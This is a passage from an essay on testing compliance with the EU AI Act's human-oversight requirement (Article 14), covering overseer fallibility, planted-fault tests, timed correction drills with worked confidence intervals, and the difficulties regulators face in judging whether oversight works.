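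Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight to be effective and treats it as a defence against risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists those requirements, which include risk management, data quality, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A provider therefore can't lawfully sell an inaccurate system on the grounds that a person will oversee it.

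A legal duty also makes practical sense. Oversight costs money every day and prevents a disaster perhaps once in several years, so a company under pressure will be tempted to cut it, as Uber did with its test crews. A duty makes such cuts harder to defend and gives the overseer a reason to insist on a working stop button.

Johann Laux accepts that overseers are fallible and wants laws to be written with that in mind. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), he borrows from democracies, which limit officials' power instead of trusting them to use it well. His principles include making overseers justify their decisions, giving them limited terms and having several people decide together. With Baum, he also recommends that an independent person review the work of front-line overseers, and that software flag where an overseer's judgement differs from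 an independent benchmark.

Green and Laux both want institutions to stop assuming that a human will catch the errors, so they disagree less than they first appear to. Article 14 will have the effect Green fears if regulators only check that a company has named an overseer, but it will achieve much of what he wants if they demand evidence that the overseer catches faults.

### Planted faults, drills and timed interventions

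An organisation can measure d by mixing cases with known errors into the normal work and counting how many the overseers catch. These errors must not cause harm if missed, so a fake invoice should point to an account the company controls. Airports use a similar method, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then tells the screener whether they spotted the fake.

The test should also include cases that look odd but are fine, because a clerk who rejects everything would get a perfect score if every case were faulty.

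Small tests give only rough estimates. If a clerk catches 18 of 20 planted frauds, the best estimate of d is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. If the clerk catches 90 of 100, the interval narrows to between 82% and 95%.

Planting more faults also makes faults less rare. With ten real frauds in a million payments, 100 planted ones would make frauds 11 times as common, and the clerk may pay more attention. The score would then overstate how well the clerk would do in a normal year without tests. The simplest solution is to keep planting faults permanently, so that any extra attention lasts. Bainbridge worried that artificial failures would make operators distrust the computer, which is a reason to tell people immediately after each test that the fault was planted.

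To measure c, the organisation needs a drill that continues until staff have corrected a simulated fault. Someone starts the fault without warning, and an observer records when staff notice it, diagnose it, decide what to do and stop it. The drill should sometimes take place at a bad moment, such as just after a handover, when Citigroup's mistaken order arrived.

The average correction time can be misleading. Suppose that a fault does serious harm after five minutes, and that ten drills take 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 9 and 12 minutes. The average is four and a half minutes, which is below the five-minute limit, but two of the ten corrections came too late. The estimate of c is therefore 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 97%.

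These results match the figures of 0.9 and 0.8 in the payments example, which gave a combined success rate of 72%. But if both true values were at the bottom of their ranges, the rate would be only about 30%. A few tests are enough to expose oversight that hardly works, but not to show that it is good. They also cover only the faults that someone thought to plant.

### Why compliance is hard to test

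A regulator using such tests must first decide what counts as a pass. Article 14 sets no numerical threshold, and Baum and Laux note that there is no ground truth for "safe enough". A 72% success rate might be acceptable for a process with one minor fault a year but unacceptable for one with ten fatal faults a year.

It is also unclear whom to test. Article 14 mainly binds the provider, who designs the controls before knowing who will use them. A provider could show that trained volunteers catch most planted faults in a quiet room, and a hospital could then have one nurse use the same controls on a busy night. The deployer's own staff would therefore have to take the test too, and repeat it after a major software update, a rise in workload or a change of personnel.

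Automation bias is particularly hard to prove because an overseer who accepts a wrong output may have been biased, faced a difficult case, or lacked necessary information. To separate these causes, a tester needs a comparison group that handles the same cases without the AI, as Skitka had. Few companies will run this comparison for every system they buy.

Going through a checklist takes much less time than testing whether oversight works. An inspector can confirm in an afternoon that a company has a named overseer, a training certificate and a stop button, but Knight's compliance staff had also confirmed that the firm's controls worked before those controls failed. The Commission has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and could use them to ask deployers of the riskiest systems for the results, including failures, of timed drills and tests with planted faults. Companies might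 plant easy faults, so an outside body would have to choose at least some of them.
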